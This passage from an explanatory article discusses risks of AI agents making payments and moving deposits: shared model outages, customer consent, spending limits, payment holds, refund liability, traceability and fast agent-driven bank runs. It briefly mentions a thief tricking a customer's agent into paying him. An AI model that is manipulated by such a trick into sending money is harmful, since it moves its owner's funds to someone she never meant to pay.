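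Many agents could also stop at once without anyone deciding to halt trading. The FPC noted that recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed how a fault at one supplier can disrupt many firms. If most agents ran on a few companies' models, a failure at one of those companies would take all of its customers' agents out of the market, both buyers and sellers. The same would happen if the company withdrew a model it had found unsafe, which might be the right decision for AI safety but come at a bad time for the stock market.

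### Consent, limits, delays and refunds

A customer who lets an agent spend her money consents before she knows exactly what it will buy. She might ask it to book a holiday for up to £2,000 and leave it to choose the holiday, whereas in a shop she sees the price before she pays by card. Breeden said that one of the main questions for regulators is how customers should give this kind of consent, particularly for a series of payments.

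A spending limit fills part of the gap. Limiting the holiday agent to £2,000 per payment isn't enough, since it could make five payments of £1,900. The customer also needs a limit on the total, and would be wise to add an end date and a list of permitted sellers. Some British bank-to-bank payments already have both a per-payment cap and a monthly cap. But a spending limit can't prevent mistakes that fall within the budget, such as spending £1,900 on a non-refundable holiday in the wrong week.

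A bank could give a customer time to notice a problem by holding any payment above £500 for an hour and sending her a message. She would approve a few large purchases and leave the groceries to her AI agent. With perhaps two decisions a week instead of a thousand a day, she would be far more likely to read each request. The drawback is that a cheap flight may have gone by the time she replies. British payment firms can already hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but an agent's honest mistake wouldn't normally qualify.

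Refunds are the hardest part, because they depend on who was at fault. Under British payment law, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But if a thief tricks a customer's agent into paying him, or the agent misunderstands her, she authorised the agent but never wanted that payment. The bank can say that it followed a valid instruction. The seller may have delivered what the agent ordered, and the company that made the agent may say that her request was vague.

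The FPC wants these questions of liability and redress settled quickly. It also wants traceability, meaning a record of which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Without that record, nobody can fairly divide the loss, and a bank that discovers a faulty agent can't block that agent's payments without blocking other agents' payments too. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change. In the meantime, some banks restrict outside agents. This is the safest choice for those banks, but it stops their customers' useful payments as well as the bad ones. Breeden worries about a system of "walled gardens" in which each company's agents work only with its own partners.

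None of these protections is designed for agents that do exactly what their owners want. Suppose a bank holds £50 billion of deposits, and a million of its customers have told their agents to keep £10,000 of savings wherever the interest rate is highest. A rival raises its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and within an hour the agents move £10 billion, a fifth of the bank's deposits. On the first day of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, frightened customers tried to withdraw a quarter of its deposits. Here, customers could be asleep while their agents moved the money, and every transfer would be properly authorised and within its limit.

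The FPC warned in November about deposit movements of this kind, which would leave banks and officials less time to respond. Banks could slow them by delaying large transfers by a day, but a family might need that money to complete a house purchase. If a bank's terms allowed it to impose a delay in an emergency, a well-designed agent might read them and move its customer's savings at the first sign of trouble, before the delay began.
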